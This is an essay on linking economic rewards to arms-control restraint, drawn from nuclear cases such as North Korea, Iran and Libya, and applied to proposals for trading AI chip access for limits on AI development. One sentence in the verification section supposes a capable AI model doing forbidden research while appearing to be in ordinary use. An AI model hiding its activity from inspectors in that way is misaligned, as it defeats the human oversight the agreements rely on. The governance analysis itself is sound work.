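Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the negotiators of the 1960s feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is much less clear how far the offer of technology explains the low number of nuclear states.

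One problem is that the reward helps a country do what the treaty forbids. Fuhrmann found in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire bombs. The assistance trained scientists and created a nuclear bureaucracy. Part of the pattern may reflect who received the help, because suppliers often favoured allies with dangerous neighbours. But if assistance makes a bomb cheaper, it also raises the payment needed to keep a country from building one. In the example above, cutting the cost of building from 15 to 5 raises the necessary payment from 35 to 45. The same problem would arise if governments offered AI chips as a reward.

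Countries outside the treaty could also get the reward. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed a group to control their sales, but until 1992 the group didn't require customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. In 2008 it exempted India from this requirement, though India had still not joined the treaty. A country deciding whether to join could see that countries that stayed out sometimes got the technology anyway.

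Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue instead that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other states from getting the bomb. Both had learned early on that proliferation disrupted their alliances. They coerced the states that resisted, much as the leading members of a cartel discipline the others. The bargain still matters in this account, because coercing the holdouts was practical only if most states complied willingly. Coe and Vaynman find support for the theory in the negotiation of the treaty and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

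In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for weapons. The United States threatened both the financing for a civilian reactor and the wider alliance, and South Korea gave up the plant. The threat was a case of enforcement linkage, but the alliance was worth far more to South Korea than anything the treaty offered.

Sceptics doubt that the treaty changed much. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises their view that states join because they have little intention of building a bomb, so membership results from restraint rather than causing it. It also notes, however, that the operators of nuclear power plants may press their leaders to comply so that foreign supplies continue. If so, the technology offer could work slowly, by creating a domestic group that benefits from compliance.

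### North Korea's frozen reactor

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for economic rewards from the United States. The freeze covered its small reactor at Yongbyon, the plant that extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and two larger reactors still under construction. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and an international consortium to build two modern reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal trade and diplomatic relations.

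The negotiators ordered the steps so that each side held something back until late in the project. North Korea stopped work first, and the oil followed in yearly instalments. North Korea could wait until the new reactors were well advanced to reveal how much plutonium it had already made, but it had to satisfy inspectors on that point before receiving the reactors' key nuclear components. It would finish dismantling the old site when the new reactors were complete.

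IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed that the freeze held for eight years. The rewards came more slowly. Congress, under Republican control from 1995, disliked the deal and had to approve money for the oil, and the oil often arrived late. Washington lifted few sanctions before 2000. The consortium's target date for the reactors was 2003, but it poured the first concrete only in August 2002.

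That October, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and within about two months North Korea had expelled the inspectors and begun to restart Yongbyon. It recovered 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for about half a dozen bombs, and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

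Spaniel's model, as Duck of Minerva points out, assumes that nobody can build weapons in secret. North Korea kept the visible part of the bargain and collected the oil while it secretly worked on the other route to a bomb. It also had reason to doubt that the larger rewards would ever come, so even a government that wanted to keep the deal might have pursued a secret program as a fallback.

Cutting off the oil punished the breach but gave up a freeze that inspectors knew was working. A proportionate response could have withheld the promised reactors and continued the oil shipments, though it would have been hard to defend to a Congress that already thought the United States was rewarding a cheat. The agreement's eight years were still useful, because North Korea never finished its own two larger reactors, which American officials had expected to produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs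 a year.

### Iran and the payer that left

In the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The relief began in January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed these steps.

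The parties also agreed that if one of them complained to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, the UN's earlier sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Iran's only comparable recourse was to resume enrichment.

The United States, which controlled most of the economic reward in the Iran nuclear deal, was the first party to break it. President Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The renewed American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that dealt with Iran, so European firms left even though their governments wanted the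 deal to survive.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step, as a state would if it wanted its payments back. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA figures in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and in September the Europeans used the penalty clause to restore UN sanctions. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

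In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end that war. The Associated Press (2026), in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, reported its terms from a draft that American officials read to journalists. The memorandum differs from the 2015 deal mainly in the order in which each side delivers what it promised.

| | 2015 deal | 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
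| **Enriched uranium** | At most 300 kg, enriched to 3.67%, for 15 years | Iran at least dilutes its stock; method and timing still to be agreed |
| **Economic relief** | After inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps | Starts before a nuclear agreement; US waives sanctions without ending them |
| **Inspection** | Continuous monitoring of enrichment, with access to other sites | IAEA supervises the dilution; the two sides dispute when access begins |
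| **Penalty for a breach** | UN sanctions return automatically | No comparable clause |

A comparison in Small Wars Journal (2026) concludes that relief now comes before verification. The United States accepted this partly because it wanted Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that the 2015 deal never mentioned. This negotiation linkage helped produce an agreement, but the two sides postponed the nuclear limits, giving themselves 60 days to settle them. In his essay *Iran/US MOU*, the former British diplomat Carne Ross quotes the memorandum's single sentence on enriched uranium and finds the wording too vague to understand.

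The dispute over timing began within a week. The head of the IAEA indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the interim deal, but an Iranian diplomat insisted that they would visit only after a final deal (Associated Press, 2026, *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*). In November Iran told the agency that it couldn't discuss monitoring while it faced military threats. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites.

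The IAEA can no longer say how large Iran's uranium stockpile is or where it is. It is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but hasn't let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran may be hiding a weapons effort, but it would have reason to keep inspectors out even if it weren't, because they would learn what survived the bombing and where an attacker should aim next. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran to respond to Qatar offer allowing IAEA inspetion* describes a Qatari proposal to trade further sanctions relief directly for access. This would tie economic rewards to verification again, but it couldn't protect Iran from another attack.

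### Libya gives up its programme at once

Libya, by contrast, handed over its programme before receiving most of the reward. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and longer-range missiles, and it accepted immediate inspections. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried away about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, and a ship took much more in March.

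The United States eased most of its trade sanctions on Libya in April 2004 and released frozen Libyan assets in September. It restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The two sides had no detailed public treaty with a timetable, but the steps followed one another closely enough for each side to see how the other responded.

Spaniel's model implies that the rewards should have stopped once Libya could no longer resume its programme, but they mostly continued. One reason is that both sides gained from them. American companies wanted Libyan oil, so the United States would have saved nothing by cutting off trade. Libya's programme was also far from producing a bomb, so smaller rewards were enough to persuade Libya to give it up.

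Libya used the little leverage it had left. In November 2009 it held up its last shipment of highly enriched uranium, about 5 kilograms, and complained that the United States hadn't delivered what it had promised. It let the shipment go a month later.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him that October. Britain and the United States had not promised to protect his government from an uprising, and they intervened over its attacks on its own people. But a nuclear-armed Libya might well have deterred them. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the disarmament deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it. Economic rewards may be a poor substitute for weapons that a government wants in order to stay in power.

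Monitoring was also less complete than it seemed. After Gaddafi's fall, the new authorities found chemical weapons that his government had never declared. The nuclear part of the deal held up much better, probably because Libya had handed over the equipment rather than just promising not to use it.

It is hard to tell how much of Libya's decision the economic offer explains. The talks began around the time of the American invasion of Iraq, and in October 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi may have feared an attack. But Libya had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s, so the reward probably mattered as well.

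### Adding a demand to a working deal

The United States left the Iran deal partly over missiles, demanding something Iran had never agreed to give. It made a similar move against the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and in that case it is easier to see which agreements suffered.

President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, took office in 1969 with a policy they called linkage. Progress on arms control and trade would depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere, above all on help in ending the Vietnam War. Moscow gave less help than they hoped for, but the arms talks opened that November anyway. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships docked. Neither government was willing to sacrifice arms control for Vietnam, and two weeks later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, received Nixon in Moscow, where they signed a treaty limiting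 missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The Soviet Union would repay $722 million of its wartime debt, and the United States would charge Soviet goods its ordinary tariffs instead of the much higher ones it applied to most communist countries. Congress had to approve the tariff cut.

By then the Soviet government had imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, most of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying ordinary tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. At first the threat seemed to work. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. Jackson then pressed for firmer and more public assurances, which the Soviet leaders saw as interference in their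 domestic affairs.

Congress passed the amendment in December 1974 and separately capped new government credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. In January 1975 Moscow refused to bring the trade agreement into force. The cap may have mattered as much as the emigration clause, because it reduced the reward just as Congress was demanding more in return.

| | After January 1975 |
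|---|---|
| **1972 trade agreement** | Never took effect |
| **Soviet debt payments** | Stopped after $48 million |
| **Jewish emigration** | About 13,000 in 1975, down from 35,000 in 1973 |
| **1972 arms agreements** | Remained in force |
| **Grain trade** | A new five-year agreement in October 1975 |
| **Joint space flight** | Went ahead in July 1975 |

The debt payments stopped because the 1972 settlement had made most of them conditional on the tariff cut. The agreements that survived had no such clause, and both sides still gained from them. The failed link damaged the trade deal and, for a time, hurt the people the amendment was meant to help. But the damage did not spread to everything else the two governments did together, as models of contagion might suggest it would.

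Soviet emigration recovered to about 51,000 in 1979, although Soviet goods still faced the higher tariffs. Emigration seems to have depended more on the general state of relations than on the law. Romania accepted the emigration condition and received ordinary tariffs from 1975, subject to yearly review. The offer to Romania had included the condition from the start, whereas the Soviet Union had already signed a deal without it.

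Other disputes eventually affected arms control. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set aside a second treaty on offensive missiles, which the two governments had signed that summer. Both still largely kept to its limits for several more years without ratifying it, apparently because they preferred the limits to an arms race even after the political bargain around the treaty had ended.

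### What the alliance data show

Famous cases can mislead because historians write more about bargains that collapsed spectacularly than about those that never got past a first meeting. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) tried to avoid this by collecting data on both failed and successful negotiations over military alliances in Europe between 1860 and 1945. He tested whether an offer of trade cooperation made a treaty more likely.

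Poast used matching to compare talks that included a trade offer with otherwise similar talks that didn't. The offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. If half of the talks without an offer had succeeded, we would expect about 86 per cent of similar talks with an offer to succeed.

Some of this large effect may have another cause. Negotiators may offer trade when they can already see that a treaty is close, and matching can adjust only for differences that the researcher has measured. Poast's later book stresses a factor that is hard to observe from outside. According to the ISSF roundtable on the book, alliance talks tend to succeed when the parties agree on whom to fight and how, and to fail when their war plans clash and they have attractive alternatives. Governments with compatible war plans might also find it easier to discuss tariffs.

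The 36 points measure only the effect on whether states signed an alliance, not whether allies later fought. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied that second question using buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. Allies are strongly tempted to abandon buffer states because invaders often cross or occupy them. Poast found that trade provisions made even these alliances more credible.

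Compliance is difficult to measure here because a credible alliance deters attack, so its members seldom have to fight. The result also applies only partly to arms agreements. A country that trades heavily with a buffer state may fight to keep invaders out because it would lose a market, whether or not anyone threatens to end the trade if it doesn't fight. A country that has promised not to build a weapon usually has no such interest in keeping its word. It complies only if it expects to keep the reward by complying and lose it by cheating, and in 2018 Iran learned that it could lose the reward without cheating.

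## Could access to chips and markets secure restraint in AI?

Several proposals would reward governments for restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) with access to the specialised chips that developers use to train and run advanced models. A government that cheated could lose that access. Some proposals would add access to foreign markets for AI products. None has been put into practice, so the case for them rests on theory and on comparisons with trade and arms control.

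### Why chips offer leverage

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and very few companies can make them. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands can build the machines that print their finest circuits. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). By contrast, each item that the main nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

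Buyers also have to keep buying, because new chips outperform old ones so quickly that a stockpile loses much of its value within a few years. Access is therefore a continuing reward that a supplier can stop after a breach. A ban would also affect few other products, since Belfield puts these chips at less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

Governments could agree to modest restraint, such as requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They could also agree to severe restraint, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of computation. Testing costs a small fraction of the cost of developing a model, while a training limit means giving up the next generation of models. A reward large enough to persuade a government to require testing may therefore be far too small to persuade it to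 accept a training limit.

### What each proposal makes conditional

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement adapts the NPT's bargain to AI chips. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. To comply, a country would track its chips and regulate its developers, who might have to assess the risks before a large training run and submit to independent tests before releasing the model. Within its borders, the country could likewise let only companies that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of chips. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

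*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of international standards.

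Members might also have to enforce these restrictions to keep their own certification. Punishment would then be the default, and governments would have to make a political effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues warn, however, that the exit of one key market could set off a cascade. Members could easily stop trading with a small country that left, but if a very large one left, each would have to choose between that market and its own certification, and they might prefer to relax the rule together.

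The proposal covers only civilian AI, because most advanced development takes place in private companies and military arms control would take longer. Leaving out military AI makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but a government that wanted to cheat could move the work into a military programme.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" combines three commitments. Members would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep outsiders from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the burden of the other two commitments, and could be cash, cheap access to models or computing capacity. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to both hardware and software.

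The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Members would place under supervision every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. They would also restrict research that could make the limits ineffective.

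Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from each other but would by default refuse to sell them to outsiders. In a separate post on countries that stay out, MIRI adds access to the coalition's computing clusters as a reward for joining and import bans on outsiders' AI services as a penalty for refusing.

| | What a country must do | What it gets | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure Chips Agreement** | Meet an international agency's safeguards | Imports of advanced chips | No more large chip sales |
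| **Certification** | Meet minimum standards, and perhaps enforce the trade limits | Trade in AI products and chips | Import and export bans |
| **Chips for Peace** | Regulate AI, share benefits, keep risky systems from outsiders | Chips, models and other aid | Expulsion |
| **MIRI's agreement** | Obey training and research limits, accept supervision of chips | Supervised chips and safe applications | Loss of chips, sanctions, finally force |

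All four combine participation linkage with enforcement linkage, since they use access both to attract members and to keep them compliant. But access does little to restrain the main supplier. Nobody can threaten to cut the United States off from Nvidia, an American company. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold what TSMC and ASML make, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

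Under MIRI's agreement, then, lost chip sales would do little to hold the United States to its promise. It would have to fear an AI race more than it wanted to win one. The draft also lets members sabotage or destroy another country's AI facilities as a last resort. But its governing council, initially just the United States and China, would act only by consensus, which seems to let either country block a ruling against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI authors. It proposed a council of 15 that would decide mostly by majority vote. That would remove the veto, but the two powers might not join a council that could outvote them.

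### When the reward helps the cheat

A country that gets AI chips in return for restraint can use them to train a forbidden model, whereas it can't use low tariffs to break a promise about its river. Civilian reactors created the same problem for the NPT, and it changes the incentive constraint.

Suppose that a country would gain 30 points by cheating with the chips it already has, and would lose nothing else by it. Foreign suppliers now offer access worth A points per period, which ends after a breach. The imported chips also raise the gain from cheating by k points for every point of A. The agreement can hold if

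30 + kA ≤ A × δ/(1 − δ).

Each extra point of access adds k to the gain from cheating and δ/(1 − δ) to the loss from punishment. More access therefore helps sustain restraint only if k is below δ/(1 − δ). This threshold is 1 at δ = 0.5 and 4 at δ = 0.8. The table shows the case of δ = 0.5.

| Access per period (A) | k | Gain from cheating | Loss from punishment | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 30 | 0 | −30 |
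| **50** | 0.4 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **100** | 0.4 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| **50** | 1.2 | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| **100** | 1.2 | 150 | 100 | −50 |

If k is 0.4, a generous enough offer secures restraint. If k is 1.2, every extra chip makes a breach more tempting, so the supplier would do better to offer nothing. Patience can reverse this; at δ = 0.7, the loss in the last row rises to 233, and the agreement holds with 83 points to spare.

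These numbers are invented, and k would be very hard to estimate for a real country. But the constraint suggests that stricter limits are harder to enforce with chips, not only because they are more burdensome but also because they reduce the chips' lawful value. Suppose a country that only has to test its models gets 100 points of lawful value from imported chips and could gain another 40 by misusing them. Under a ban on large training runs, it could lawfully use the chips only for smaller models and existing ones. Their lawful value might fall to 50, while the gain from misuse might rise to 60 because competitors are holding back. That moves the country from the third row of the table to the fourth, and its 30 points of slack become a shortfall of 40.

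### Which rewards can a supplier take back?

A country that cheats keeps the chips it has already received, so it doesn't lose all its access in the next period, as the calculation above assumes. Suppose chips last four years and the country replaces a quarter of them each year. After a cut-off, it loses 25 points in the first year, 50 in the second, 75 in the third and the full 100 from the fourth year on. At δ = 0.5, this loss is worth 47 instead of 100. With k at 0.4, cheating gains 70, so an agreement that had 30 points of slack is now 23 points short.

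The delay matters less to a patient country. At δ = 0.9, the punishment keeps 86 per cent of its force. But δ also reflects how likely the game is to continue, and a government that expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years may not care much about losing chips in the fourth year.

O'Keefe recognises that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Scher and colleagues would require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. A country that left in order to race would have good reason to refuse, so this requirement also relies on the threat of force.

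Chips that need regular permission to keep working would solve much of the problem. Belfield describes a component that would slow or stop a chip unless it received a fresh cryptographic certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could then cut off chips that had already been delivered. Scher and colleagues also provide for remote deactivation, but think mechanisms able to withstand a capable state will probably take two to five years to develop. Buyers would also have to trust the issuer. After the United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying, a government might hesitate to run its hospitals and banks on chips that a foreign rival could turn off.

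*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes the more modest proposal that the United States restrict chips less if they have security features that make smuggling or misuse harder. This would give chip makers a reason to build such features, but access would depend on the chip's security rather than on how the buyer's government regulates AI.

Rented computing power is easier to withdraw. A data-centre owner can close an account at once and look for signs of a forbidden training run while the customer is using the machines. If this supervision cut k from 0.4 to 0.1, access worth 100 would leave 60 points of slack at δ = 0.5. The customer could still train a model before anyone noticed and keep a copy of it.

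The owner of the data centre also has to be part of the agreement. *2028* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. American export law covered the sale of those chips but not their remote use. Renting out chips can therefore give more control than selling them, but it may give none if the data centre's owner is outside the agreement.

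Finished AI services give a country many of the benefits of AI without giving it any chips. A provider can cut off a user immediately, although the user can keep what it has learned. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. A service that is good at AI research could also help a country design a forbidden system.

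Sharing the model itself is riskier. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that one country can use a model without leaving less for others, and suggests that the United States could share its best models with China instead of racing or disarming. A copy costs nothing to make, but the supplier can't get it back and can only threaten to withhold the next version. That threat is strong while models improve quickly, but weak if the shared model is already good enough to help build its successor.

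Market access barely helps a country break the rules, apart from the revenue it brings. Governments may also be more willing to withdraw it, because an import ban protects their own AI companies. But software crosses borders easily, and Trager and colleagues expect governments would need better ways to control it. Losing access would also matter little to a country with a huge home market, or one that wanted AI mainly for its army.

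| Reward | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does it help a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaking equipment** | Only spare parts and servicing | Yes, for many years |
| **Delivered chips** | Only future deliveries, unless it can disable them remotely | Yes, for a few years |
| **Rented computing** | Immediately | Yes, unless the owner monitors its use |
| **Finished AI services** | Immediately | Somewhat, by helping with research or training |
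| **Market access** | Quickly, if border controls work | Very little |

Scher and colleagues treat the top two rows differently for this reason. Even between members, sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

The supplier's own losses also affect whether its threat is believable. A chip maker that cuts off a customer normally loses revenue and may lobby its government to relent. While chips are scarce, as Belfield described them in 2024, it can sell the same chips to someone else and lose little revenue. A glut would make the threat harder to carry out.

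### How the threat can weaken

Even in the favourable case, where access is worth 100, k is 0.4 and the cut-off is immediate, the loss from a breach exceeds the gain by only 30 at δ = 0.5. If domestic chips could replace more than 30 per cent of the lost access, the threat of a cut-off would no longer deter a breach.

By one measure, China is far from that point. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But this compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output, which China doesn't need to match to replace the chips it would import. O'Keefe warns that if China builds an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace will be much weaker unless China is a member.

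Better methods can also reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. Restricting research makes the agreement more effective but also more intrusive, since inspectors would have to interview scientists as well as count machines.

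Imperfect verification narrows the margin between the expected loss and the gain, as domestic chips do. If a breach has a 30 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the expected loss falls from 100 to 70, which only equals the gain. Two fairly small weaknesses together have almost the same effect. If domestic chips replace 15 per cent of lost access and a breach has a 15 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the expected loss is about 72.

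Inspectors would find the largest sites easily. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the prohibited one, so a single small site poses little threat. Inspectors would have more trouble telling what a known data centre is doing. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could limit those connections. That wouldn't stop a capable model from doing forbidden research while it appeared to be in ordinary use.

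A decisive lead would be more damaging, because every punishment in these proposals comes after the breach. Suppose cheating has a 10 per cent chance of producing AI so powerful that nobody can punish the country that has it, and that this AI would be worth another 200 points per period. The expected gain from cheating then rises from 70 to 90 and the expected loss falls from 100 to 90, which uses up all 30 points of slack. For a country that expects to win, the breach is in effect the last period of the game, so the prospect of losing chips later can't deter it.

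MIRI accepts that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought the others couldn't stop it in time, and that some of them might then join the race. Scher and colleagues try to make such a dash take longer by gathering chips in known places and allowing limits on chip production. Destroying the chips would make it take much longer, perhaps a decade or more, but states could then no longer be offered access to those chips in return for restraint.

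If superintelligence would kill everyone, the winner of the race would gain nothing, and a government that believed this would need little persuading to hold back. Linkage has to work on governments that don't believe it, or that think their own scientists could keep such a system under control. The gain from cheating also looks largest to these governments.

### Deny the chips and keep the lead

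Anthropic would rather keep the chips from China than bargain over them. In an essay, it argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but that a shortage of computing power holds them back. It says the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, remote use of chips abroad and the copying of American models. A study it cites estimates that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

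The lead is supposed to serve safety as well as American power. When two countries are nearly even, companies rush out products and governments hesitate to regulate. A comfortable lead gives democracies time to set the rules, and Anthropic thinks safety talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. It also fears that the Chinese government would use the most advanced AI for repression and war. Denying China chips has a practical advantage too, because it doesn't depend on China keeping a promise. It directly reduces what China could gain by cheating, since China would have fewer chips to use.

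But denial makes the incentive constraint harder to meet. A country that can't get chips however it behaves has no access to lose, as in the first row of the earlier table. Belfield similarly argues that, compared with the current export controls, a Secure Chips Agreement would at least give China a way to earn access. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Offering chips in return for published tests would give the other ten a reason to publish that they don't have under a ban.

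A lead makes the leader more careful only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. As in Spaniel's model of arms bargains, a country that expects to fall further behind each year may decide to act while it still can. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it competes with the developers it wants to deprive of chips. That is a reason to ask for independent estimates of how long the lead would last, though it doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong.

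### Sell the chips and keep the customer

The opposite view is that refusing to sell chips gives up leverage. A customer that builds its data centres and software around American chips has a lot to lose if sales stop. Refusing to sell also gives the customer more reason to develop its own chips, and it deprives the supplier of revenue that pays for research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this case against the export controls. In the example above, the threat works only while domestic chips can replace less than 30 per cent of lost access, so a supplier that wants to use the threat in 2030 should avoid restrictions in 2026 that would push its customer past that point.

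China's record raises doubts about whether sales would have this effect. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip-industry programmes years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who wanted more American chips but dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. A government can buy foreign chips for today's models while paying for factories that will make those imports unnecessary.

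Dependence is more plausible in countries that couldn't build their own chip industry, and Anthropic agrees that America should sell to them. It wants other countries to adopt American AI so that they don't rely on Chinese systems. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes two aims that such offers can serve, drawing countries into a coalition for safe AI and securing the American lead. These aims can conflict, for example when a country regulates AI well but also buys Huawei equipment. A safety coalition should reward that country, but a campaign for market share should not. A government that sees others lose access for choosing the wrong supplier will learn to choose suppliers carefully, but it may do nothing about safety.

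In either case, the buyer's dependence secures restraint only if the seller says what would make it stop selling and is prepared to stop. Selling without conditions gives the buyer the means to break a future agreement and no reason to keep it.

### Keep safety out of trade disputes

A third view is that rivals should cooperate on safety whatever happens to their trade. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* takes the Cold War as its model. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing to sell reactors and gain a military advantage. The collapse of their trade deal in 1975 showed that agreements without a clause tying them to trade could survive when the trade bargain failed.

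The case for keeping a safety agreement separate is strongest when the agreement would hold by itself. Suppose a hotline for AI emergencies would last 50 years on average. If the two governments tied it to a chip deal with a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the hotline would last less than five years on average. Many of those collapses would have nothing to do with AI safety, because chip sales also depend on disputes over Taiwan, tariffs and industrial policy.

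In the early steps of MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Each country would mostly benefit from these measures as long as the other kept to them, and would gain little by stopping.

Limits on training are different, because each country would give up something its rival might take. Keeping such an agreement separate from trade protects it from trade disputes but doesn't increase what a country would lose by breaking it. In a version of the MIRI proposal published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still concede that the political will for such limits doesn't exist. If the two governments feared the technology enough, they could keep the limits without any link to trade. Otherwise they would need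 something else to lose, and access to chips would be a poor choice unless the supplier could cut it off before the buyer finished training.

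## Have governments traded chip access for restraint so far?

By early December 2026, no government had publicly agreed to limit its AI development in return for chips. The United States has traded chip access for other things, such as protection against smuggling, investment in American data centres and a share of Nvidia's revenue. It has also suspended some export controls to keep China exporting minerals.

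### A quota for countries that guarded their chips

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 by BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came closest to the proposals for conditional access. About 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries had a quota of roughly 50,000 chips each through 2027. A government could double its quota by signing a technology-security agreement with the United States, and a company could buy more if its data centres met American security standards.

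Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, described the aim as giving the largest chip clusters and the best American models to buyers that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". These conditions were mainly meant to keep chips from reaching China and prevent the theft of model weights. Protecting weights is a modest form of AI restraint, but a country could meet the conditions without testing its models for dangerous capabilities or limiting what it trained.

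Exporters had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chip companies and allied governments had protested against the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the department stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

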